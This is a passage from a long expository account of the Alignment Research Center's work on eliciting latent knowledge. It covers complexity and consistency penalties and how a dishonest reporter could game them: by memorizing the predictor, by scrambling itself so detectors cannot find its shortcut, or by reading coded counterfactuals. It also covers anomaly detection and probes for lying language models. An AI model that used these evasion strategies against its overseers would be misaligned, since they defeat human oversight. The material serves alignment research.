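The check therefore has to cover conditional probabilities, or how likely one thing is given another. For example, a person expects that when someone unlocks the door, people sometimes come in. The dull candidate fails because it gives almost every event far too low a probability. To pass, an alternative has to reproduce the ordinary course of events as a person understands it, which takes many more bits.

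A poor reporter can make the check trivial, just as a poor predictor can. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of work with Christiano before the ARC report, considers a test of this kind on a simulated grid of cells. The test compares two ways of getting a human description of a future state. One translates the present state into human terms and steps it forward by the human's rules. The other steps the state forward by the true rules and then translates it. A good translation should give the same result both ways, but a translation that maps every state to an empty grid also passes, since an empty grid stays empty in the human's model. A test that rewards confident predictions has the same weakness, because it pushes the translation towards the most rigid parts of the human's model.

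The scheme with two heads has related problems. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), a follow-up written after joint work with Christiano, lists several ways for a dishonest model to take advantage of the condition that the heads agree:

- The model can alter the people inside it so that they avoid awkward situations. It never has to work out what somebody would say after living for a million years if its people always choose not to live that long.
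- It can put its entire world model into the second stage and require that each part of every training example be predictable from the rest. This requirement specifies much of the world model for free, possibly including natural language, and then there is little left for the honest head to save.
- If the heads have to agree only on questions that people understand, the model can contain people who understand nothing. The follow-up calls this the "rocks for brains" problem.

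According to the follow-up, the free use of training examples is probably fatal to the original scheme. Checking agreement over all possible inputs, instead of the training examples, should remove that problem, but those inputs include the people who understand nothing. The post suggests checking only basic facts that one can identify without a model of the human, which it says should be feasible. Christiano had proposed holding the honest head fixed while training improves the agreement, so that simplifying the world would bring no reward. He was uneasy about this because it makes the algorithm harder to analyze as a whole.

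ARC's report does not settle what consistency should mean in general. A consistency check must allow for human mistakes without letting everything pass, and it needs a suitable set of situations to cover. Christiano and colleagues postponed the question because none of their approaches would work even with a perfect check.

### The penalty in bits

The following numbers are invented, and they assume that the search succeeds and that each reporter is consistent with the real predictor. The predictor takes 1,000 bits. The translator takes 300 bits, and the cheapest predictor consistent with it takes 900, so its penalty is

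1,000 − 900 + 300 = 400

The human simulator takes only 100 bits, but a predictor of 60 bits is enough to be consistent with it, so its penalty is

1,000 − 60 + 100 = 1,040

A penalty on size alone would have favored the simulator by 200 bits. This one favors the translator by 640.

A translator of 300 bits can force the alternative up to 900 only because the consistency check brings in the person's expectations, which supply the rest. Suppose size means the length of the shortest program, with no limit on its running time. One such program could contain the reporter and the check, go through all predictors from the smallest up, and output the first that passes. The shortest alternative therefore can't be much longer than the reporter and the check together, so in the example the person's expectations must contribute about 600 bits. If they contributed nothing, no reporter could have a penalty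 much below 1,000, and the translator's lead over the simulator would shrink to about 40 bits at best. This is close to the limit that Christiano suspected in his earlier scheme. The size of the honest reporter's advantage thus depends heavily on how much people know about the world and how much of that knowledge the check can use.

### The simulator that memorizes its predictor

A dishonest reporter can also work with very few predictors. Christiano and colleagues describe a simulator that stores a description of one predictor and compares it with the actual predictor before each answer. If they match, the simulator reports what a person would believe. Otherwise, it answers nonsense. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, so a penalty on the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with would be zero.

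The comparison takes little computation because the reporter can check just one randomly chosen piece of the predictor's computation for each question. It will then sometimes give nonsense answers when paired with a predictor that differs anywhere. A few such checks can easily make the reporter more sensitive to the predictor's details than an honest translator, which may ignore details that have no bearing on human concepts. If the rest of the loss penalizes only computing time, the memorizing simulator has the lower loss whenever simulating a human is much faster than translating.

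A penalty on size makes the reporter pay for the stored description. With the 1,000-bit predictor, the memorizing simulator takes 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 bits, and its cheapest consistent alternative is the real predictor itself, so its penalty is

1,000 − 1,000 + 1,100 = 1,100

The translator, at 400, still does better. But if the predictor takes only 50 bits, the memorizing simulator takes 150 bits and its penalty is 50 − 50 + 150 = 150. The translator still takes 300 bits. The real predictor is consistent with the translator, so the translator's alternative can't be larger than that, and its penalty is at least 300 however precisely it fits.

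| Predictor | Reporter | Size of reporter | Cheapest consistent predictor | Penalty | Penalty if the difference between predictors counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | Direct translator | 300 | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 bits | Human simulator | 100 | 60 | 1,040 | 9,500 |
| 1,000 bits | Memorizing simulator | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 50 bits | Direct translator | 300 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
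| 50 bits | Human simulator | 100 | 20 | 130 | 400 |
| 50 bits | Memorizing simulator | 150 | 50 | 150 | 150 |

In the column of ordinary penalties, the memorizing simulator never has a lower penalty than the plain one, because every bit it stores adds a full bit to its penalty. With the small predictor, the plain simulator has a lower penalty than the translator, 130 against 300. A designer might respond by giving more weight to the number of predictors a reporter works with. The last column does this by multiplying the difference between the real and the alternative predictor by ten. The plain simulator then has a higher penalty than the translator in both cases, but the memorizing simulator has the lowest penalty in both. The heavier weight adds nothing to its penalty, since the difference for it is zero, whereas the translator is penalized for the 100 bits of the large predictor that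 it leaves undetermined.

In general, let K be the size of the predictor, and let t and h be the sizes of the translator and the plain simulator. The memorizing simulator's penalty is K + h and the translator's is at least t, so the translator certainly loses when

K < t − h

Here t − h is 200 bits, so the penalty fails if a predictor is simple to describe but complex to translate from. This can happen when a predictor has many variables but uses the same few rules over and over, because the translator becomes complex when the predictor is large, even if the predictor has a short description.

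### A small set of rules for a large world

Conway's Game of Life, the earlier example in which a predictor keeps its facts in fixed places, is also a clear case of this. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell is dead. These rules fit in an 18-bit table, with one bit for each combination of the cell's state and its number of live neighbors, from zero to eight. With this table, a predictor can compute a 1,000 by 1,000 grid for 100 steps, which gives 100 million variables.

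Christiano and colleagues suppose that the people in this world, who see only block totals, explain them using seven types of object. Two are catch-all types for confusing patterns. "Active" objects grow and shrink at random, and "Stable" ones stay still. The other five behave in specific ways. Type D, for instance, is the glider, which Active objects emit on 2 percent of steps. A person can then answer questions about where objects will be. For example, the D at location (4, 10) at time 30 will be at (5, 11) at time 34.

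The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that each object corresponds to. A glider's pattern at any moment fits into nine cells, so storing it takes at most nine bits, but the pattern of a 10,000-cell object could take up to 10,000 bits. The human simulator needs only the person's rules about how such objects move and where they come from, and Christiano and colleagues expect these rules to grow more slowly than the number of cells. For large enough objects, the translator is the more complex reporter, while the laws of the world still take 18 bits.

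The spot check is also simple in this world. The memorizing simulator picks a cell at random and reads its state, along with the states of that cell and its eight neighbors one step earlier. It uses its copy of the table to look up what the cell's state should be, and answers nonsense if the cell's actual state is different. The check reads ten cells out of 100 million, and leaving aside how the predictor chooses its starting grids, the copy adds 18 bits to the simulator. A translator takes thousands of bits, and it can save at most 18 of them by helping to specify the table.

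Simulation in this world can also give dangerous answers. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, the people protect something valuable behind thick walls of unchanging cells. An intruder replaces part of a wall with a changing pattern that keeps its total cell count constant. The people see the same totals, so the simulator reports that the wall is intact. The predictor tracks every cell, so the translator would report the breach.

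Low-level physics is like the Game of Life in that a few laws govern a very large number of parts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that follows individual atoms. Today's neural networks look quite different. A network with a trillion parameters that can't be compressed much would be hard to memorize. This would favor the translator over the memorizing simulator if the translator's parameters revealed much about the network.

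### Whether the people in the world make it complex

The short rules leave out the starting conditions. To predict what happens in a room, an atom-level predictor also needs to know that rooms often contain certain arrangements of atoms called people. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the predictor is necessarily complex, since it includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology. Memorizing the predictor would then take a lot of information, and the penalty might favor the translator again.

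They doubt that this rescues the penalty. Both reporters fully determine how people answer questions, so each helps equally to describe the people in the predictor. The simulator doesn't have to memorize the people, because agreement with its answers already constrains them. Suppose the predictor consists of 50 bits of physics and 500 bits about people. A simulator that memorizes everything has a penalty of 650, more than the translator's 300. But a simulator that memorizes only the physics takes 150 bits, and its alternative has to reproduce the people anyway. If its answers determine the people completely, its penalty is 550 − 550 + 150 = 150.

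To win, the translator would have to make up the difference on the rest of the predictor. If the starting conditions include 200 more bits about the furniture, the locks and the habits of burglars, and the translator's definitions determine these too, its penalty stays at 300. The simulator has to memorize them, so its penalty rises to 350. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the starting conditions is about things other than how people answer questions, and on whether the translator's vocabulary covers those things. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the matter completely settled.

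Instead of storing the people, a predictor could also describe a much simpler starting state from which people evolve, or contain a learning procedure that produces them from simpler data. Its description would again be short, though running it could take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues would treat such a predictor like others that learn while they run, which raise separate difficulties.

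The penalty fails on simple predictors because the translator's parameters were meant to help compress the predictor, and a predictor that is already short cannot be compressed further. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider using consistency to shorten the reporter instead of the predictor.

### Simulators that are hard to adapt

The memorizing simulator has an obvious weakness. If one removes the comparison with the stored predictor, what is left is an ordinary human simulator that works with a vast number of predictors. According to the Alignment Research Center, two entries in its contest proposed to penalize a reporter also when someone could easily transform it into a version that works with many predictors. One way to write this is

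penalty = the largest value, over all modified reporters, of log(number of predictors the modified reporter works with) − cost of the modification

where leaving the reporter unchanged counts as a modification that costs nothing. Take the 50-bit predictor again. The plain simulator's cheapest alternative took 20 bits, so the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with is 50 − 20 = 30. If removing the comparison costs 10 bits, the memorizing simulator gets 30 − 10 = 20. The translator could also become a plain simulator, but only if someone replaced all of it with a new one, which costs 100 bits. That modification isn't worth its cost, so the translator gets 0. If this penalty counts tenfold and the reporter's size is added, the totals are 350 for the memorizing simulator and 300 for the translator, and training prefers the translator.

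ARC replies that the simulator can be obfuscated, or scrambled into a form that computes the same answers but hides how it does so, and that nobody could then find the comparison and remove it. Turning the obfuscated simulator into a reporter that works with many predictors is as hard as training a human simulator from scratch. The same is true of the translator, so both get a penalty of 0. If the scrambling adds 80 bits, the simulator's size is 230, and its total is lower than the translator's 300.

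ARC mentions indistinguishability obfuscation as an extreme illustration. This cryptographic technique would scramble programs so thoroughly that two programs of equal size that compute the same function can't feasibly be told apart. ARC notes that researchers widely consider such obfuscation plausible. A reporter in this form would be useless for anything except asking it questions. Much simpler scrambling would be enough against the contest entries. If translation is complex enough, the human simulator also starts out so much simpler and faster than the translator that it remains so after scrambling.

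The same reply defeats the proposals in related entries for detecting a simulator by its knowledge of people. Some would train another model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations. Others would measure how little the reporter must change before it predicts people well, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of people. These tests need a kind of human behavior that differs from the answers in the training set, such as what people say when they are unsure. A scrambled simulator can do badly on all such tests, and access to it doesn't make it easier to learn to predict people.

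Under ARC's rules, a scrambled simulator counts against the penalty if its loss would be lower than the translator's, even if gradient descent might not find it. To find it, training would have to pass through partly scrambled reporters, with the penalty improving gradually along the way. A trainer who relied on this obstacle would be betting that training can't find a reporter with a lower loss than the translator.

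## Attempts to repair the penalties

Most of the penalties so far evaluate a reporter on states that the predictor reaches by itself. Abram Demski, another entrant in ARC's contest, proposed editing the predictor's state and checking whether the reporter's answers change as they should.

### Editing the predictor's state

The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure as follows:

1. Run the predictor on a training example and let a person question the reporter about it.
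2. Choose a counterfactual of the form "what if the answer to question Q had been A?", either at random or at the person's suggestion.
3. Search for the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter answer A to Q.
4. Recompute everything that is downstream of the change.
5. Ask the reporter a variety of other questions about the new state.
6. Have the person judge whether the answers are plausible, and penalize the reporter if they are not.

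Suppose the diamond is safe in the original example, and the counterfactual is that a robber has it in his pack at 2:00. With a direct translator, the edit has to change the predictor's variables for the diamond's location. Recomputing then moves the diamond with the robber, and the translator reports his location as the diamond's at 2:05. A human simulator answers from the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, so the smallest edit may alter only the frames around 2:00. Nothing is computed from those frames, so the later footage stays the same and the simulator may report that the diamond is back on its pedestal at 2:05.

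The person also knows what is true in the edited case, because she chose it. A trusted operator who steals the diamond to produce labelled data is limited to thefts that she can think of and carry out. With edited cases, the person only has to name the outcome, and the search over the predictor's state fills in the other details.

The procedure makes the most sense when the predictor literally does inference in a Bayes net. It is also much easier if the reporter is local, meaning that each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. The reporter can't be local if the predictor keeps a list of claims in no fixed order, because nobody knows in advance what to change or recompute.

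For such predictors the trainer needs some other definition of a small edit. ARC takes the example of the sparsest one, the edit that changes the fewest activations. A dishonest reporter can exploit this by watching one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal:

- If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human.
- If somebody has altered the signal, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of a counterfactual. It then simulates a person who sees the footage and answers questions on the assumption that the counterfactual is true.

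Suppose, for illustration, that moving the diamond convincingly takes changes to 300 activations. Twenty on-off activations can encode about a million different counterfactuals, so writing to the signal takes at most 20 changes. The search for the sparsest edit therefore writes to the signal, and the reporter gives the answers that the person expects. Those answers pass every consistency test, although the edit has moved nothing in the predictor's picture of the room. A trainer could add random noise to garble the message, but the reporter could use a code that repeats each of the 20 activations five times. That would take at most 100 changes, which is still fewer than 300.

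Another idea in ARC's results fails in a similar way. The predictor would stop partway and have the reporter translate its state into human terms. A second AI would do some inference in the person's model, and the reporter would translate the result back for the predictor to finish. Reporting what the person would believe would save the predictor no work, since it has to forecast the footage before the reporter can simulate those beliefs. A true description could save some work, but the reporter could also save work by describing an imaginary computer in the corner of the room that runs a calculation the predictor needs, and saying that its output matters a great deal. The second AI would do the calculation, though the description would have almost nothing to do with the room.

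### Training reporters in sequence

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed reaching a complex predictor by small steps. The trainer builds a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each. The penalty applies only to what changes between neighbors:

loss for reporter k + 1 = answer loss + λ × size of the change from reporter k

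ARC hopes that direct translation is the simplest or fastest way to answer questions about the first predictor, and that adapting a translator to the next predictor is always easier than switching to a simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first translator takes 20 bits and each of the next 40 predictors requires a 7-bit update, so the last translator takes 300 bits, while a human simulator takes 100 at any stage. A complexity penalty on the last reporter alone would favor the simulator by 200 bits. In the sequence, the choice at each step is between a 7-bit update and a switch that takes about 100 bits, so the reporter remains a translator throughout. The total size of the updates doesn't matter as long as each one is smaller than the switch.

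ARC notes that this resembles a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers. They expect a system trained to be honest early to stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it honest and making it dishonest would take a larger one.

The argument requires every update to be small, which a gradually changing predictor does not guarantee. In ARC's counterexample, a predictor acquires a second way of making forecasts, which ARC calls a new mode. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor might at first track objects such as gliders and later learn to track individual cells. There may be no intermediate method between the two, but the predictor can still move smoothly from one to the other by averaging their forecasts and gradually giving more weight to the cell-based ones.

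The translator has to add a new dictionary for the cells. While the cell mode has a weight of 0.1 percent, the reporter can leave it out with almost no increase in loss. As the weight grows, leaving it out makes the answers worse, and training adds a component once that component reduces the answer loss by more than λ times its size. If the new dictionary takes 300 bits and a simulator takes 100, training adds the simulator first. The reporter then translates the old mode and simulates a person for the new one, and its honest part matters less as the cell mode's weight grows.

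The predictor might still pass through intermediate modes. For example, it might simulate most of the grid as gliders but an important region as cells, and learn an internal translation between them, which would let the reporter adapt gradually. ARC replies that the hard cases are those in which translation is more complex than either mode. In those cases, the predictor could improve its forecasts more by using the same bits for the cell mode, until that mode replaces the old one.

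This failure depends on a sudden change in the predictor. If real predictors change how they represent the world only gradually as they grow, the sequence could work.

### Letting consistency fill in the translator

The sequence avoids a long description of the translator by spreading it over many steps. Christiano and colleagues suggest shortening the description itself. In their unrealistic example, the predictor reasons about quarks. Nobody knows which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, but people know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and that they occur in the earth's mantle. A reporter could leave a blank where its definition of "diamond" should be and fill it with whatever arrangement fits these facts. The few facts that identify a diamond might take less space than the simulator's complete model of how people think about diamonds. The procedure is:

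1. Train the first part of the reporter, which describes a family of possible functions.
2. Search the family for the function that agrees best with what people expect.
3. Answer the training questions with the completed reporter.
4. Adjust the first part to lower the loss that remains after the search.

Only the first part counts toward the complexity penalty. The reporter can also do the search once, before it sees any particular situation, and reuse the result.

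The Game of Life shows how much this could save. The 3 by 3 square that holds a glider has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The people in that world know that a glider has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. For any one diagonal direction, only four of the 512 patterns fit this description, and they are the shapes that one glider takes in turn. The five-cell condition excludes the empty square, which would otherwise pass because it looks the same wherever it moves. The reporter therefore needs to store only the instruction to look among 3 by 3 squares, not the pattern itself. For an object of 10,000 cells, the instruction "look among 100 by 100 squares" is hardly longer. But nobody could list 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so the search would have to rely on something like gradient descent, which might not find the right one.

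This helps when the predictor itself has a short description, which is where the penalty for working with many predictors fails. If consistency also shortened the translator, Christiano and colleagues think the predictor and translator together might take fewer bits than the predictor and simulator together.

The difficulty is choosing a family of functions that excludes the human simulator. The simulator meets people's expectations very well, so the search will return it if the family contains it. In the glider example, the small square excludes the simulator, as a short fixed list of cells did earlier. A designer can't exclude it this way when the predictor keeps facts in unpredictable places.

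Training could learn the family too, and Christiano and colleagues see this as the main advantage of the approach. In a sense, they spend the rest of their report trying to design such a preference by hand. But they do not know whether a suitable family exists, and they think leaving machine learning to search for one gives little reassurance that the problem has a solution.

### Recovering the translator from a mixed reporter

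The stop-early reporter, which translates the predictor's state unless it can first work out what a person will believe, contains a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues would like to extract it, which would be fairly simple if the trainer knew the shortcut in advance. She could fix the shortcut, search for the component that scores best when combined with it, and then use that component alone.

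In the earlier example of the ripped screen and the burglar who gives up, a translator combined with the shortcut has an average total of 43 steps. The shortcut doesn't reduce the simulator's total, which remains at least 65, because the simulator already waits until the person's belief is certain. The search therefore selects the translator, which reports the unseen theft correctly once the trainer removes the shortcut.

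In general the trainer doesn't know which shortcuts a reporter will use, because they depend on the predictor, the person's model and the training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore turn to imitative generalization, a method that searches for information that helps people do a task well instead of training a model to do the task directly. Here the steps would be:

1. Give a person, with help from AI systems, the task of answering the training questions under the structural penalty.
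2. Search for information, such as a translation or a list of shortcuts, that lets her get the lowest total loss.
3. Once training is over, ask her to use the same information to answer truthfully, ignoring the penalty.

The person would know that the information included both a translation and tricks for saving computation, and she could leave out the tricks.

Two conditions must hold. First, the penalties must make direct translation a useful part of the best strategy. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible but less than 50 percent likely, and their estimate covers only this condition. Second, the search must find shortcuts at least as well as ordinary gradient descent does. A person's prior knowledge should help with this, but the search has to express each shortcut in a form the person can use, which may take more computation than building it directly into a network. If the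 search missed a shortcut that gradient descent would find, the best strategy it could offer the person might no longer include the translator.

A powerful reporter may also reason about how to achieve a low loss and recognize that a given input could never have appeared in training. Its answers on such inputs could be bad in ways that no list of shortcuts predicts. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that their techniques already come close to handling a predictor with unfamiliar concepts, and that most of the remaining difficulty comes from models that do their own optimization.

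### Asking why the answers are consistent

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about an approach that focuses on why a reporter's answers match what people expect. For example, people expect a dropped object to fall, and any successful reporter has to give answers that agree. A direct translator's answers agree because the predictor has some internal structure that corresponds to falling, which the translator exposes, whereas a human simulator's answers agree largely because it searches for explanations of the footage that a person would find consistent.

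A reason here is a way of verifying that the predictor and reporter together are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run both on many inputs and observe that the answers are consistent. A better reason might be much shorter. For example, people expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. If each of these facts has its own neuron and a large weight connects the two neurons, that connection explains most of the agreement. The explanation may also have to include how active each neuron usually is, which must be verified too.

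Training would then search for a reporter together with a reason why it is consistent, and could penalize the reason. Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

One repair is to favor reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation. The translator's consistency might follow from a few local connections in the predictor. An explanation of the simulator's consistency has to account for the patterns in the footage and then derive the person's beliefs from them. It isn't obvious that this explanation is always longer, because "the reporter searches for answers that fit" is a short account of most of the consistency.

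Another proposed repair is to prefer reasons that depend on facts about the predictor over those that depend on facts about the reporter. This comes closest to the intuition, but its proposers don't know how to define it.

The last is statistical. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches the corresponding parts of their models. Then

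odds of H after finding a reason = odds of H before × P(reason, if H is true) / P(reason, for a random reporter)

Suppose the odds of H start at one in a million. A reason that would turn up with probability 0.1 under H, and with probability one in a billion for a random reporter, multiplies the odds by 100 million and raises them to about 100 to 1. The simulator's agreement is weaker evidence, because once somebody notices that the reporter contains a search for consistent answers, they would expect that agreement whether or not H is true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the odds stay near one in a million.

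This would be hard for a bad reporter to get around. If it found a new way to be consistent, the reason would often involve its own reasoning about what training rewards, and an explanation would reveal that. The scrambled simulator remains a problem, though, because scrambling could make the reason for its consistency very hard to find. Christiano and colleagues called the approach "pretty vague" and said they had no good answer to what a reason is or how to use one.

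### What became of the search for reasons

ARC's research moved toward that question. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an overview written before the programme took its present form, describes work on heuristic explanations. These resemble the explanations interpretability researchers look for in a network, but they are formal and may rest on plausible assumptions instead of proofs.

One intended use of these explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection. If an explanation accounts for a model's good results in training, a good result it doesn't account for has come about in some other way. In the vault, the explanation for footage of a diamond would be that a diamond is in front of a working camera. The owner could reject a plan that produces the same footage by hacking the camera, without asking a reporter anything.

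By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had concentrated on a narrower goal. The goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025) is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as one can by running it on random inputs. Eventually, that output would be the verdict of a detector for catastrophic behavior. Suppose the detector fires only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it fire even once. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

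ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For any type of network and any setting of its parameters, there should be an explanation, no longer than a constant times the length of the parameters, from which an algorithm can produce an estimate with

running time ≤ constant × (time for one run of the network) / ε²

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The required time and error are those of a sampling estimate that uses 1/ε² runs, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. An explanation could meet this requirement trivially by stating the answer. ARC therefore splits the input in two and requires estimates to be accurate on average over random choices of the first part, so there are too many answers to write down.

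The algorithm must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and may not assume that unseen behavior resembles what it has seen. Suppose a network takes 30-bit inputs, a simple analysis suggests an average output of 0, and 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2³⁰, about one in ten million, until an explanation shows why the other inputs should also give 1. This requirement is meant to handle models that, like a human simulator, behave well on every example anyone checks and badly elsewhere.

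These explanations may be as large as the network, and people need not understand them. This avoids one difficulty of interpretability, which is that a predictor's concepts may have no short translation into human terms. But as a result, an explanation doesn't by itself tell an owner whether the diamond is safe. Someone still has to turn it into a penalty on reporters or a test for anomalies.

Scrambling a network could also hide its structure from any such analysis. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. *Competing with sampling* includes a version of the conjecture in which finding the explanation takes about as long as training the network. If both took the same time, the total would double, which ARC considers a small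 burden if it avoids a catastrophe. Applied to reporters, this would mean examining the simulator while training builds it, before there is a finished scrambled program to decipher.

The results so far concern simpler objects. In 2025 ARC reported a mechanistic method that matches sampling at estimating how much randomly chosen half-spaces overlap, and extended it to some other random problems. The 2026 account describes an algorithm that, averaged over random weights, estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure. According to the account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate, and continued failure there would be "a huge red flag".

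The same account describes anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the account's author can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), reports a similar difficulty with the original problem, which made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

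A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* wanted a less ambitious programme that would test and improve the assumptions behind such analyses, and might also improve interpretability, instead of seeking the foundations of a universal theory. Someone replying from ARC's side called this probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) directs readers to a sequence of posts on the obstacles by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. One question is whether any loss function could make the right tradeoffs between explanations, for example between recording separately that apples fall and that pears fall and finding the law behind both. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) includes an argument for optimism. Ordinary training faces the same difficulty, since a network has too few parameters to memorize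 every fact and must somehow compress at the right times, yet it learns. The analogy gives some reason to think that a suitable loss exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute it efficiently.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) he describes two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation for a network's behavior is not much harder than finding the behavior by training. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10 percent, and sees a significant probability that, if the effort fails, this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. In 2021 he had given perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case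 solution to eliciting latent knowledge was possible. That estimate covered only whether a solution exists, while the newer one also covers whether ARC succeeds in time.

He still believes explanations will help define loss functions by the causes of the regularities people observe, which was the purpose of looking for reasons. ARC has spent little time recently on defining such loss functions because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

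## Tests on trained models

No known experiment compares a reporter trained under one of these penalties with a reporter trained without it. The nearest evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label such as "true" or "false" from a network's activations, and from language models trained to describe another network's activations in words.

A probe's accuracy may not show whether a penalty works. If people can answer the test questions, a probe for what people believe would score as well as a probe for the truth. A direct test needs questions on which people's beliefs are false, a training set without such questions, and a comparison between probes trained with and without the penalty. Most of the experiments below lack at least one of these.

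Tests on trained models mostly report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

### Reading from early layers

The closest thing to a test of the downstream penalty is a study by Mallen and colleagues, now several years old. They fine-tuned eight base language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a rule that produces plausible mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition set, for example, the rule marks a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high.

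They then trained linear probes on each layer, using only Alice's prompts. On these prompts, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output, so a probe could learn either. This is the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, with the model's own output in place of a person's belief. Testing the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ, shows which one they learned.

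Probes on early layers found little signal of any kind. Probes on middle layers usually continued to give the correct answer for Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed to use the earliest layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

with AUROC measured on prompts like those in training. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule picks the earliest one that reaches 0.88. Like the downstream penalty, it gives up a little accuracy on labelled cases in return for reading earlier.

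At the layers this rule picked, the best probing method recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In the hardest test, probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best method then reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that imitates Bob and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts, so it recovered 75 percent of the gap.

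A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts could still read the truth from the final layer with an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as for Alice. Both answers were available in the late layers, but in this setting probing earlier layers favored the truth over a rival answer that fitted the training labels equally well.

But a rule about depth could easily exclude the rival. For Alice, the model's output is the truth, so the model cannot settle its output before working out the truth. The experiment resembles the ripped screen case, where the truth becomes certain first. The robber counterexample depends on the opposite order, which none of the 96 models was built to have.

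Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano had described in 2022. They fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that lay far from it. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.94, averaged over the supervised probes. The anomaly in this test was a completely different way of answering, triggered by a name, and hidden tampering might be much harder to detect.

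Later work gives less support to any fixed rule about depth. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes to detect deceptive answers from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, reading activations at either 20 or 66 percent of the network's depth. They expected the deeper layer to work better. The table gives the AUROC of their plain linear probe on four kinds of lie absent from its training data. The last column is for a probe that was trained on the same kind of lie it is tested on and reads the activations on a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

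| What the model lies about | Depth 20% | Depth 66% | Trained on the same lies, depth 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it has to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Hazardous facts, in multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The early layer was better for the hazardous facts and worse for the first two kinds of lie. In the last row, both probes did far worse than guessing. Given one honest and one deceptive answer, they rated the honest one as more deceptive about 87 percent of the time. The last column suggests that the network contained the information and that probes trained on other lies found something else. Layer depth did not determine which of the two a probe found, and a layer's accuracy on the training distribution could not have predicted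 this. These probes detect lying, not whether the diamond is in the room, so the results bear only indirectly on the downstream penalty.

### Reading few numbers

No one has directly tested a penalty on the number of activations read either. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from probes that take a reduced input and do about as well as probes that take the full input.

Moustafa and colleagues included a probe that first reduces the activations to two numbers, one meant to track truth and the other whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Its AUROC, averaged over both depths and all four kinds of lie, was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for the linear probe on the full activation vector. They also tested probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On Gemma-2-27B, these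 probes performed similarly to probes on the original activations.

So using a small input reduced accuracy only slightly. But an average near 0.5 means that neither probe worked on unfamiliar lies, so their similar scores are not evidence for a penalty. Each feature, and each of the two numbers, is computed from the whole activation vector, so these methods don't limit what ARC's entrants wanted to limit and are closer to the compression proposals. A compressor might itself simulate a person, and neither comparison can detect this, because neither includes a prediction of what people would believe.

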